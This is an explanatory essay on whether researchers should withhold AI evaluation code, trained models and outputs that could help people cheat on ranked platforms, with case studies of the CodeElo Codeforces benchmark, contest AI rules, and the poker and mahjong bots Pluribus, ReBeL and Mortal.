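# Withholding AI evaluation code and outputs that could be used to cheat on ranked platforms

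## What do researchers withhold, and which rules could it help someone break?

Codeforces is a website for programming contests, where a typical round gives users about two hours to solve about five problems. Users submit programs, and the site's online judge runs each one against hidden test cases and reports within moments whether it passed. Researchers can use the judge to measure how well a language model programs. They need only a short script that collects the model's answers, submits them to the site and reads the verdicts. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated 33 models this way in *CODEELO*. Someone else could use the same script to submit a model's answers during a live round under a person's name, and that person would get credit for the result. Quan's team published its problems and method but withheld the script.

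Some researchers test AI systems on platforms where people compete for rank or get paid for honest participation, such as contest sites, online card rooms, and survey panels. Publishing everything lets outsiders check the results, but it may also give someone a working way to break the platform's rules, so some researchers publish only part of their work.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation artifact is anything produced to run or record a test of an AI system. Artifacts differ a good deal in how useful they are to an honest checker and to a cheater.

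| Artifact | What a checker learns from it | What a cheater gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Whether the researchers chose recent and suitably hard tasks | Almost nothing after the contest, when everyone can read them |
| Hidden tests (the judge's unseen test cases) | Whether a program that passed is really correct | Something to fit a program to, if a site or teacher sets the problem again |
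| Prompts | What the researchers asked of the model, and how much help they gave it | A wording that works, usually one that anybody could have written |
| Submission scaffold (the code that enters answers on the live platform and reads back results) | How many attempts the model had, and whether the verdicts came from the real judge | A ready-made way to take part without doing the work |
| Scoring code | Whether the verdicts add up to the published score | Next to nothing |
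| Trained system | Whether it performs as reported, on any task the checker likes | The skill itself |
| Generated outputs (what the system produced during the test) | Whether each single success happened | Finished answers, wherever the same task comes back |

Researchers often have no hidden tests to withhold, because the tests belong to the platform and the researchers have not seen them. Researchers who do have hidden tests can release them with a warning. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a study of how models solve contest problems, includes some course assessment material. It acknowledges that releasing complete test suites makes problems less useful for later hidden-test exams, and advises educators not to reuse the included problems that way.

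Code that automatically submits solutions can break a platform's rules even when its user is honest. *CodeHacker* (2026), a paper on programs that hunt for flaws in contest solutions, flatly prohibits testing such agents on public judges, because automated traffic slows the service for human contestants and could crash it. Not every site objects, though. For *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), researchers submitted model-written solutions to LeetCode.cn after confirming their usage limits with its staff, and they sought no platform benefits from the accounts.

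Deciding whether to release the trained system is difficult because the same abilities make it useful for checking the results and for cheating. In an early example from poker, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) reported superhuman play in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* but released their code for a different game, Liar's Dice.

Generated outputs need separate treatment because both cheaters and platforms can use them. Anyone can resubmit a published contest solution if the same problem comes up again. For an old Codeforces round, publishing one adds little, because all solutions become public after a contest anyway, as Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAIR*, a study of AI in programming contests based on 37 interviews and a survey of 207 contestants. Game records are even less useful to a cheater, because the same mahjong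 hand almost never recurs. Survey answers are probably more useful, because panels often repeat standard questions. Platforms can use published outputs to recognize copies and perhaps some close variants, but little else. One organizer whom Pan and colleagues interviewed already generates sample AI solutions for a broader purpose, to help spot suspicious patterns on the scoreboard.

In September 2024 MikeMirzayanov, the creator of Codeforces, announced that the site counts a match between two contestants' programs as evidence of cheating if the matching code was not on the public internet before the round. If a researcher posts code before a round, moderators can therefore compare submissions against it, but a contestant who copies it also has an excuse for the match. The excuse matters only where old code solves a new problem, which is rare outside standard algorithms.

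### What a rating is worth, and to whom

A ranked platform is an online service that orders its users by measured performance, under rules about who or what may take part. Codeforces does the ordering with a version of the Elo rating, a number for playing strength whose differences predict results. In the standard formula, a player rated *A* beats a player rated *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

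Two contestants with equal ratings have even odds. A contestant rated 200 points higher wins about 76 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91 percent. Codeforces assigns colored titles by rating, from Newbie (below 1200) to Legendary Grandmaster (3000 and up).

People want these titles for job prospects as well as pride. Pan and colleagues heard that in some regions a high Codeforces rating can get an undergraduate a well-paid job directly, and one contestant blamed employers' reliance on a single leaderboard for the market in cheating. Those employers are relying on ratings earned without supervision. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) contrasts Codeforces, which has no proctoring, with the big in-person finals, where organizers ban AI and watch the contestants.

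Cheating harms employers who hire based on false ratings. It harms a larger number of contestants, because a rating measures skill relative to other users and each place a cheater takes pushes someone else down. In a Codeforces post, *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, SirOcylder (2025) complained of such unfair rating shifts. Cheating also takes up organizers' time. A moderator at Luogu, a Chinese contest site, told Pan and colleagues about catching two hundred AI cheaters in one evening and seeing them return the next week with new accounts.

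It is less clear how much the rankings themselves suffer. When the Japanese site AtCoder tightened its rules, it said in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement of Generative AI* that the overall effect on ratings was not significant at that point, but it reported widespread dissatisfaction and a great loss of enjoyment. Participants can apparently stop enjoying a contest well before its rankings become meaningless, so a researcher who looks only at rating distortion will underestimate the harm.

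### Rule-breaking and fraud

Using AI in a rated round that bans it breaks a participation rule, which is a matter between the user and the platform. These rules vary and change, so whether a scaffold counts as a cheating tool can depend on the contest and the date. Codeforces bans AI during contest rounds but allows it for practice on archived problems. AtCoder's heuristic contests, where entrants seek the best score instead of an exact solution, broadly allowed generative AI but banned automated improvement loops until the site revised its policy for the short contests, as *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains.

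Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a person commits fraud by false representation if they dishonestly make a false representation, intending by it to make a gain or cause a loss of money or other property. This definition is hard to apply to someone who cheats only for a colored title, but it fits much better when someone cheats for prize money or tells a paid survey panel that a human filled in the answers.

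The survey industry has a clear case of fraud that did not require AI. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, announced charges against eight people over $10 million billed for fraudulent market survey data. A third man has since pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market Survey Conspiracy* (2026). The buyers included scientists. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* describes a psychologist who had just used one of the firms for a federally funded project and learned of the indictment while polishing manuscripts.

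Some conduct both breaks a platform's rules and misleads a customer. In a comment on *Should I release the trained model of my mahjong AI?* (2022), a post by the programmer Equim-chan, one reader described shops that climb the ranks on a customer's account, advertising play by hand while using a bot. This breaks a rule that opponents rely on, and a customer who believed the advertisement did not get what he paid for.

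### Checking a result, and what a release adds

Reproduction means getting the reported result again using the original code and data, as when a reader downloads a study's saved solutions and scoring code and arrives at the published rating. Replication means getting a comparable result with independently built code or newly collected data, as when a second team writes its own scaffold, runs the same model on later contests and gets a similar rating. A missing scaffold makes a full reproduction impossible, but it only makes replication slower and more expensive. The field uses these terms loosely. For example, Quan and colleagues invite others to "independently reproduce" their method, which would be replication in this sense.

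Something is dual use if it can serve both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. For example, a mahjong program that finds the best discard can review a learner's finished game or play in the learner's place. Nearly everything in the table above is dual use to some degree, so the label alone is little help in deciding what to withhold.

A more useful measure is marginal uplift, the extra rule-breaking that a release makes possible beyond what would have happened without it. If 200 people would have used AI in a round anyway, and 210 do so after a release, the uplift is ten people. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) justifies its publication partly on this basis. The researchers had shown that malicious votes could shift the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes. They told the site in August 2024, worked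 with it on defenses, and then published, arguing that similar work was already out and their paper would add little risk. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a study of hacking contests, similarly argues that its findings might help someone game a competition but that the community already knows what the models can do.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they are judgments by people who wanted to publish, and neither includes an estimate. An estimate would be hard to make because nobody has a good count of existing cheating. Pan and colleagues examined 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025 and found that the site removed around 2 to 3 percent of participants in the two easiest divisions and 0.18 percent in the hardest. Those figures cover every kind of detected cheating, and Pan and colleagues think the official record shows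 only a small part of the misconduct.

### Other reasons for keeping things back

Researchers also withhold material for reasons unrelated to cheating on platforms. One common reason is to keep test answers out of the text that future models learn from, since a test is worthless once a model has memorized the answers. Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026), in *EA-Graph*, published the design of their test for coding agents but share the generated test cases and answers only on justified request. Each copy carries a canary, a marker string unique to the requester, which would reveal a leak. That precaution suits their problem, but it would not stop someone from requesting a submission scaffold and quietly using it in a ranked contest.

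Researchers also withhold information to protect the privacy of people who appear in the data. The study of hacking contests mentioned above identifies its interviewees only by pseudonym and blurs details of their circumstances, because the community is small enough that readers could guess who they are. A company that sells access to a model has reason to keep its weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained system) secret to protect its income, whether or not anyone would misuse them.

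Large-scale physical or cyber harm, such as that caused by a pathogen recipe or a working attack on a hospital network, is more severe than cheating on a ranked platform and harder to undo. Codeforces can remove a cheater from its standings, but nobody can reverse an outbreak that way. Arguments for secrecy about such dangers do not automatically apply to a contest site. Hacking contests fall in between, since a system that wins them may also be able to break into real computers.

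Developers may also have several reasons for withholding something, and even they may have trouble saying which one decided it. Early in 2022 Equim-chan had built a strong mahjong program, later released as Mortal, and asked other players whether to publish the trained model along with the code. The biggest worry was that "cheaters will definitely exploit it" in ranked games. People already seemed to be selling bots based on akochan, an older public program. But publishing the model would also save researchers from having to train their own and let players review their games at home. Equim-chan released the code that April without the model's weights, training data or training settings.

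By May, Equim-chan had largely played down the first worry. The programmer wrote in the comments that a cheating bot does not need to be especially strong and that determined sellers could train their own, so a release would affect convenience more than outcomes. At that stage, Equim-chan planned to publish the model once an improved reviewing tool was ready for ordinary players. In August, Equim-chan said there were no longer plans to release it and gave a new reason, that the online reviewing service already did what the program was meant to do. Equim-chan had earlier considered paid features to keep such a service running, and had worried about its standing against NAGA, a paid competitor.

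Equim-chan was still warning in the comments that widespread cheating could drive players away and shrink an already small community, so the fear of cheating was not necessarily a pretext. But preventing cheating and protecting a service call for different terms of release. Someone worried only about ranked play could give the weights to a known researcher who promised to keep them out of ranked lobbies, while someone protecting a service might refuse even that. Equim-chan had noted the same ambiguity in the post about GPT-3, a language model whose weights OpenAI never published, perhaps because it was too easy to misuse or because it was worth too much money.

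## What did the CodeElo benchmark withhold, and what could others still check?

CodeElo, from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its tasks were 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests, covering about six months of 2024. Quan and colleagues rated 33 models in January 2025. Anyone could download 30 of them, and companies offered the other three only as a service. The team withheld the code for the bot that submitted the models' programs to Codeforces. The bot submitted them after the contests had ended, so no contestant lost a place in the rankings to a model.

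### Why the programs went to Codeforces

Contestants see only a few sample inputs for each problem. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of numbers in a list add up to a given total. A program that tries every pair will get the samples right but run out of time on a list of 200,000 numbers. The hidden tests include lists like that because the problem setters know which shortcuts contestants will try.

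A researcher who lacks those tests has to write substitutes, which may be too weak to catch incorrect programs or so faulty that they reject correct ones. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of contest problems, mentions that many tests in the older CodeContests dataset violate the limits stated in the problem, so that even correct programs fail.

About 30 percent of the problems also need a special checking program. If any valid timetable is acceptable, for example, there may be thousands of right answers, and comparing a program's output with one stored answer would reject nearly all of them. Codeforces has a checker for each such problem, but outsiders often can't get it. The Codeforces user WuHongxun, writing about researchers who collect the site's data, noted that complaints about missing checker code appear in many of their papers.

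Codeforces also fails a program that exceeds the time limit on the site's own machines, and the same program might pass on a researcher's faster computer. The models in the study scored higher when they wrote C++, a fast language, than when they wrote Python.

Submitting programs to the real judge solves all of these problems, but it uses a lot of somebody else's computing power. Quan and colleagues allowed each model eight attempts per problem, which meant up to 3,096 submissions for one model and about 102,000 for all 33.

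### How verdicts become a rating

The judge's verdicts show which problems a model solved. To turn them into a rating, the team worked out where the model would have placed in each contest and then solved this equation for *r*:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Here *m* is the model's rank, *r_i* is the rating of the *i*-th human participant, the sum runs over all participants, and *r* is the model's unknown rating. Each term is the chance that one participant beats someone rated *r*, by the Elo formula given earlier, so the sum is the expected number of participants who finish ahead of that person. Raising *r* makes every term smaller, so at most one value fits a given rank, and a computer can find it by trial and error.

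Suppose a model faces three opponents, each rated 1500. If it comes first, its rating r satisfies 1 = 3 / (1 + 10^((r − 1500)/400)). The power of ten must equal 2, so r = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 1620. If it comes second, the left side becomes 2, so the power of ten must equal one half and r is about 1380.

The second-place finisher has only one opponent ahead, so strictly the left side of the equation should be the rank minus one. With that change, second place would get 1620, and first place would get no finite rating, because nobody finished ahead. In a large contest, the difference matters only for a model near the very top of the standings. Against 10,000 opponents rated 1500, rank 1,000 gives a rating of about 1882, and subtracting one from the rank raises it by about a fifth of a point.

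The team then averaged the ratings over the contests, which gives a much steadier result than a single contest would. If a model's rating had a standard deviation of 400 points from contest to contest, the average of 54 independent contests would have a standard deviation of only about 54.

These ratings estimate how a model would have done in Codeforces contests it did not enter. They depend on how the team counted failed attempts and time, since a human contestant loses points for both. Readers can at least inspect that choice, because the ranking code is public.

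### The scores, then and now

OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating in the study, 1578, ahead of nearly 90 percent of human participants. The Qwen team's own QwQ-32B-Preview came second with 1261, just above the Newbie range. Most of the other models ranked in the bottom quarter of human participants and struggled with even the easiest problems.

Those numbers are now out of date, and they were already a little behind when they appeared. The Decoder, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's larger o1 model reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests in 2024. In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a fairly small model that anyone could download, and reported a Codeforces rating of 1936. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1936 would beat one rated 1578 about 89 percent of the time, although the two ratings may be based on different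 contests.

In September 2025 a Google system solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main university programming contest, within the five hours that human teams get, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). By November 2026 the Chinese news portal NetEase was comparing AI models with champions. Its story *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) describes a problem that took the contest's champion 109 minutes and a GPT model 12.

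How well a cheater could do with a submission scaffold depends on the model connected to it. In January 2025, a cheater using most of the 33 models would have finished near the bottom of the standings. Today the same code could submit a winning entry, but a cheater can also get that entry from a chat window and paste it in by hand.

### The Codeforces rule on AI

Codeforces adopted its rule on AI four months before the CodeElo paper, just after OpenAI announced o1. On September 14, MikeMirzayanov (2024) wrote in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* that neural networks were "reaching new heights that cannot be overlooked."

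The rule covers everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants, and also applies to rounds announced as unrated. During a round, contestants may not give an AI system the problem statement, a summary, an excerpt or a sub-problem to get code or a description of the solution. They also may not ask it to explain why a submission was rejected or to find the bug that made their program crash.

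Contestants may still have a model translate the problem statement, as long as it doesn't interpret or summarize it. They may also use code completion tools for syntax and minor suggestions, and have AI write routine parts such as the lines that read the input.

Codeforces does not seem to have changed any of this. MikeMirzayanov promised to adapt the rules as the technology developed, but his post had the same wording in about April 2026 as it had five days after it went up, and there is no sign of a later amendment. AtCoder has gone further. Under the October 2025 rules announced in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, contestants may use generative AI only to translate problems, with a prompt that the site prescribes, and the site also restricts internet searches.

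Rules against AI use in contests are harder to enforce than to write. When a user asked how Codeforces would catch AI solutions that differ from one another, MikeMirzayanov replied that the site also couldn't tell whether someone had a large team supplying ideas, and that an online contest can't strictly enforce every rule. Um_nik, who coordinates rounds on the site, has written that nothing can completely prevent cheating with language models.

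The site still removes contestants. In *Goodbye 2025*, ink65536 (2026) described moving up from rank 3141 to 3017 when moderators removed other contestants after the year's last round. ink65536 attributed all 124 removals to AI, but this is a guess, since moderators also remove people for sharing code.

CodeElo's own testing did not break this rule, because the models worked on problems from finished contests. The rule also applies regardless of how a program is submitted, so copying a model's solution into the submission form by hand during a round breaks it just as using a bot does. If automated submission is a violation in itself, it must break a different rule.

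### What the team released, and on what terms

In the paper's ethical statement, Quan and colleagues said they were withholding the submission and evaluation scaffold until they had assessed the risks and got Codeforces' permission. Until then, they advised readers to rebuild the method from its description.

The team was right to ask Codeforces, which pays for the judge, deals with the cheaters, and knows far more than outsiders about how people abuse the site. But the team had already used its bot for its own study when it published this condition, so the permission it was waiting for concerned other people's use.

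Quan and colleagues later opened a code repository with different terms. It contains all of the rating calculation and ranking methods, along with a program that runs a model on a chosen range of contests. The submission step runs on the team's own system. To use it, a researcher has to fill in an agreement and email it to a team member, who reviews the request and sends back the service's address and a token, a password-like string that unlocks the service.

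This is a fairly strict form of gated access, since even approved users never receive the submission code. They send programs to Alibaba's system, which passes them on to Codeforces. The operator of such a system can cap the number of submissions, reject programs for a contest in progress, or cancel a token, none of which is possible once someone has a copy of the code.

The team also tells users who don't want the service that they can connect their own submission mechanism, and names the file where it goes. Anyone who can write that code can therefore run the whole benchmark without signing an agreement, which helps independent checking. It also means the agreement restrains only people who request the service instead of writing their own code, and someone planning to flood the judge may well write their own.

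In the repository, the team says its reasons are to prevent "meaningless mass submissions" and to comply with Codeforces policies. It does not say there that it finished the risk assessment or that Codeforces gave permission. A promise to comply with a site's policies is much weaker than the site's consent. Without a public statement from the team or Codeforces, outsiders can't tell whether the team had obtained permission, dropped that condition or was still waiting for an answer when the service opened.

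The gate could have done very little to stop a single cheater in a live round, because copying a round's worth of programs into a web form takes only a few minutes. The hard part used to be getting a model good enough to solve the problems, but DeepCoder's developers released one for free within three months of the CodeElo paper.

Automation makes a bigger difference to someone who runs many accounts or submits thousands of programs. In November 2025, the Codeforces user RDFZchenyy (2025) complained in *PLEASE BAN THE BOT* that accounts with random ten-character names were filling the judging queue, and that the wait for a verdict had risen from about 5 minutes to more than 20. Another user, Hoks_, blamed large companies, saying they were submitting AI-written solutions to train models. The users offered no proof of who owned the accounts, and nothing in their complaints points to CodeElo.

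AtCoder's *Regarding Judge Queue Delays and Future Measures* describes the same problem, reporting days of automated submissions that exceeded what the site's permanent judging machines could handle. AtCoder adds machines for contests but cannot easily afford to keep that many running the rest of the time. A researcher who waits until a contest ends to avoid disrupting it may therefore be submitting programs when the site has the least spare capacity.

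The repository's wording fits the problem of overloading the judge better than it fits cheating for rank. Restricting access to the submission service can keep benchmark runs from overloading the judge, at least when people submit through that service. It does almost nothing to protect honest contestants from losing places to people who use chatbots.

### What an outsider can verify

Someone who doubts that o1-mini deserved its 1578 has some of the needed parts and lacks others.

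| Part | Availability | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Public | Which contests the team chose, and whether a model might have seen them in training |
| Rating and ranking code | Public | Whether a given set of verdicts leads to the stated rating |
| Hidden tests and checkers | Held by Codeforces | The verdict on any one program, by submitting it, but not the tests themselves |
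| Submission service | Approved applicants only | How a model does in a fresh run |
| Submission code | Withheld | Nothing about how the original bot recorded attempts and verdicts |
| Models | 30 downloadable, 3 offered as services | Whether a downloadable model still performs as reported; for the others, only while the company offers the same version |
| The models' programs | No release mentioned in the repository | Nothing about whether a particular success happened |

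The rating method is the best-documented part of CodeElo. A statistician can test the equation, find the off-by-one quirk and see how much it matters without using Codeforces. But the equation takes verdicts as input, and the verdicts behind the published scores came through the bot.

Language models usually give a somewhat different answer each time, so a second run of QwQ-32B-Preview would produce different programs and probably a slightly different rating. That run would be a replication. To reproduce the original rating of 1261, an outsider needs the saved programs or at least the list of verdicts.

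Replication through Alibaba's service has its own weakness, because the team whose result is being checked relays the verdicts. There is no reason to suspect the team of tampering, but a bot can accidentally misread a verdict or lose a submission. A skeptic could check for this with little effort by submitting a few dozen of the same programs by hand and comparing the verdicts.

Someone could also submit all the programs by hand. At one minute per submission, the maximum of 3,096 programs for one model would take about 52 hours, which is tedious but feasible for one determined person. All 33 models would take up to about 1,700 hours. A smaller sample would be enough to expose a gross error, such as a model credited with solving hard problems that it can almost never solve. It would not be enough to distinguish a true rating of 1261 from one of 1300, especially as such ratings can shift with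 the choice of contests.

The most useful missing part is the programs that the models wrote. With those, anyone could pick a surprising success, submit the program and see whether it passes. Releasing them would give cheaters almost nothing beyond the human solutions they can already find on the site. Google published its system's solutions after the ICPC finals. The Qwen team may have had another reason to withhold the programs, or may not have thought anyone would want them, but the risk of cheating is a poor explanation.

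The programs may be on Codeforces anyway, under the accounts the bot used. In 2023, an outside programmer checked AlphaCode 2, a Google DeepMind system, in a similar way. The programmer recognized its accounts by their naming pattern and used their public submission history for 11 contests to work out a rating of roughly 1650. The programmer also found details that a summary score hides, including that one contest had been declared unrated halfway through. If the Qwen team published its account names, readers could attempt the same check on CodeElo without being given the submission code.

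### Does automated submission itself break the rules?

Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *AetherCode*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. They name CodeElo and a similar benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, and warn that using the Codeforces judge this way "raises compliance risks" because the site explicitly prohibits crawlers (programs that work through a website automatically) on its judging interface. They add that the site's limits on how often anyone can submit slow down experiments. Their benchmark comes with its own tests and needs no outside judge.

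They had a rival product to recommend, and they don't quote the prohibition or say where it appears. The terms a commenter quoted under WuHongxun's post are broader and vaguer, forbidding any use of the site that damages it or "impacts user access." The commenter concluded that collecting data without explicit permission breaks the terms. On the same reading, a few hundred submissions spread over a month would probably be harmless, while 100,000 in a week could easily slow the site for other users and so breach the terms.

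Still, the objection is a good one, and the signed agreement does not resolve it. The agreement limits who may use the bot, but Wang and colleagues ask whether anyone may run such a bot at all, including the Qwen team during its original study. If the prohibition is as they describe it, vetting applicants does not make running the bot permissible, and inviting other researchers to build a separate submission mechanism encourages them to take the same risk with their own accounts.

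Only Codeforces could remove the doubt, by giving permission or offering an official channel. Its users have proposed several such channels. WuHongxun suggested a licensed research dataset that would include the tests and checkers and be free or cheap for academics. A commenter on Hoks_'s post proposed a paid service for AI companies. It would judge their programs only when no ordinary user was waiting, and charge perhaps a dollar for 20 submissions. At that price, the largest possible CodeElo run would cost about $5,100, and a full check of one model about $155.

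Another user replied that the companies would never pay, because their current method is cheaper. That may be true of a company that trains models in secret and doesn't care who complains. A team that wants to publish its results has more reason to pay, because for a few thousand dollars it could release its submission code with the platform's consent and let anybody repeat the test.

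## What happened when game-playing programs were withheld, and when one was released?

CodeElo's makers withheld only the code that connects a model to a contest site, so a cheater still had to find a good model elsewhere. People who build game-playing programs face a harder choice, because the program itself supplies the skill a cheater needs. The developers of Pluribus, ReBeL and Mortal each withheld something a cheater would want. Nexto's developers released a working bot, and by early 2023 people were using it in ranked matches.

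### Pluribus

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, and players can bet as many chips as they have. Programs had already beaten professionals at the two-player game. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) reported that Pluribus was the first to beat them at the six-player game.

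The program learned by playing against copies of itself, starting from random play. After each practice hand, it worked out how much better or worse it would have done with the actions it didn't choose. It kept a running total for each action, called regret:

R_T(a) = Σ t · (v_t(a) − v_t)

Here *v_t(a)* is what action *a* would have earned in practice round *t*, *v_t* is what the program's strategy at the time earned on average, and the sum runs over all rounds up to *T*. The program then chose actions with higher regret more often. If its strategy lost $100 where folding would have lost only $20, the regret for folding went up by 80 times *t*. The factor *t*, which Pluribus used early in its training, quickly reduces the influence of the first, random rounds. After 100 rounds, the first round has 1/5,050 of the total weight, instead of 1/100 without the factor.

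This training gave Pluribus a rough plan for the whole game. During play it improved the plan by looking a few moves ahead, assuming that each player might then follow the original plan or lean toward folding, calling or raising. Before acting, it also calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, because opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with the best hands.

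The program didn't need much computing power. Training took eight days on one server, which would have cost about $144 at cloud prices, and the finished program ran on two ordinary processors. Brown told Business Insider that similar software could probably run on an iPhone and play only slightly worse.

To test Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm recruited 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. The professionals played 10,000 hands over 12 days, five at a time against one copy of the program. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), the researchers paid each player between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on results, to give them a reason to play as they would for their own money.

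Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or about $4.80, since the big blind (the larger of two forced bets) was $100. Luck matters so much in poker that even the result of 10,000 hands can be misleading, so the researchers used AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of how much each player gained from lucky cards. This cut the variance by a factor of about nine, making 10,000 hands as informative as roughly 90,000.

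Even so, the standard error was 25, which puts the 95 percent range at about −1 to 97. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and got a p-value of 0.028. Pluribus was very probably better than this group, but the margin is uncertain.

In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and together lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Facebook AI (2019), which built Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this format. Loeliger lost 5 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 10 thousandths, so he may have been as good as Pluribus. More hands would settle the question, but nobody outside the project can play them without the program.

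Brown and Sandholm explained why they withheld the code in a short availability statement at the end of the *Science* paper. Because people play poker commercially, they wrote, "the risk associated with releasing the code outweighs the benefits." They instead published pseudocode for the main components, which a computer can't run but which is detailed enough for a programmer to write a working version. They did not estimate the risk or the benefits in the statement.

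Brown went a little further in interviews. Smithsonian Magazine quoted him as saying that release "could be very dangerous for the poker community," but he told Business Insider that the effect on poker was only "in part" the reason for withholding the program.

He may have had the program's ownership in mind. Just above the availability statement, the paper discloses that both authors had a stake in two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which held an exclusive license to earlier code from Sandholm's laboratory. That code made up most of Pluribus. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) adds that Sandholm founded both companies and that Strategic Machine was applying the technology to poker, among other things.

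Publishing the code would therefore have given away something that Strategic Machine had paid for or hoped to sell, and the authors may not have been free to publish it at all. The worry about cheating could still have been sincere, but a reader can't tell whether it was the reason for withholding the code, because the license alone would probably have prevented release. But Carnegie Mellon and Facebook had agreed that each could use the newer, poker-specific code as it wished, except for defense work, so they might have been able to release that part.

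### Poker bots before and after Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm were protecting a game that already had bots. According to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024), a new generation of very strong bots began to appear online around 2014, about five years before Pluribus. According to Card Player's summary of Bloomberg's findings, *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*, students who had started playing during the poker boom of the 2000s built the business behind these bots, which absorbed its local rivals and sold franchises.

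An operation like that had little need for Pluribus. If it did want to copy the method, its programmers could work from the pseudocode, and it could easily afford the $144 cost. The code would have been much more useful to the far larger group of people who could install a program but not write one. Withholding it probably did keep a top-class six-player bot away from them for a while.

Hobbyists have found the pseudocode harder to work from. The programmer fedden started *pluribus-poker-AI* as a "best effort" open version of the main ideas, but there is no evidence that it ever played as well as the original.

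*Man vs. Machine*, a 2026 Card Player article, says that "black-market descendants" of university programs now play at online tables, but it offers no evidence that they came from those programs. The article's own example suggests that cheaters can win more easily by seeing several hands at the table, without superhuman strategy. It describes a video that appears to show more than 20 computers in one house, running accounts that shared their private cards.

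The newest restrictions in online poker have a similar origin. In October 2026 the site GGPoker banned all third-party software, including displays that show statistics about opponents. It was responding to a scandal over someone spying on players' hidden cards, according to PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026). Miller's *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives with no regulated US poker* (2026) reports that the ban was due to take effect on December 1 along with automated warnings. From the dates alone, a reader could easily mistake the ban for a response to better bots.

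### ReBeL

A year after Pluribus, Brown was part of a Facebook team that built ReBeL, which plays two-player poker. The team thought its method raised a new risk of cheating. Earlier programs were generally designed for players with a certain number of chips and for certain bet sizes. An opponent with an unusual stack could create a situation they weren't prepared for, and retraining took too long to do during a game. Brown and colleagues wrote that ReBeL could work out a strategy for any stack and any bet in seconds. That matters for cheating because stacks in real games change after every hand.

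ReBeL does this by turning poker into a game in which neither player has private information. In a simple version, two players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, the player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the frequencies for the card they actually hold. Both players can then work out from the action how likely each card is. For example, if a player said they would raise with every ace and nothing else, a raise shows that they have an ace.

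The announced version is strategically identical to the ordinary game, but all players have the same information. ReBeL can therefore look ahead much as a chess program does, except that it evaluates sets of probabilities instead of positions on a board. A neural network learns from self-play how good each set is for each player. The team varied the stacks and bet sizes during training so that the network could handle unfamiliar ones.

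ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a top specialist in two-player poker, and won 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 69 thousandths. It never took more than five seconds to make a decision. It also beat Slumbot, a former champion of the annual computer poker competition, by 45 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

The team said it withheld the poker code "partly" because of the risk of cheating. It released code for Liar's Dice instead because people play that bluffing game less competitively, the code is easier to understand, and the game's size is easier to adjust. In small versions of Liar's Dice, a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against ReBeL. Outsiders can therefore test whether the method gets close to unbeatable play, although they can't use Liar's Dice to confirm the poker result against Kim.

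Someone who wanted a poker bot could have adapted the released code, since the method is the same, but they would then have had to train it. Facebook's team used up to 1,024 graphics processors across 128 machines to generate practice games. The trained poker network was therefore worth much more to a cheater than the code was. With Pluribus, the code was worth more, because training cost almost nothing and the hard part was writing the program.

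Other developers had the same ability fairly soon. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, a poker training company's program that also handles any stack and bet size as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot by 0.194 big blinds per hand over 150,000 hands, about four times ReBeL's margin, though the comparison is rough because the two matches may have used different versions of Slumbot. By mid-2023, according to Card Player, players could use the program to study hands with any stack sizes they chose.

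About three years passed between ReBeL's paper and a commercial product that did what the team had worried about. It isn't clear whether releasing ReBeL would have shortened the gap. Like ReBeL, GTO Wizard AI combines self-play, neural networks and a search for balanced strategies, but other researchers had published much of that approach before 2020.

The company has never released the program itself. Players use it through a website, and researchers can test their own programs against it online. Card Player reports that modern study platforms log what users ask and compare it with hands played online, to check whether anyone was getting advice during a game. Facebook could not have monitored users this way if it had made ReBeL available to download.

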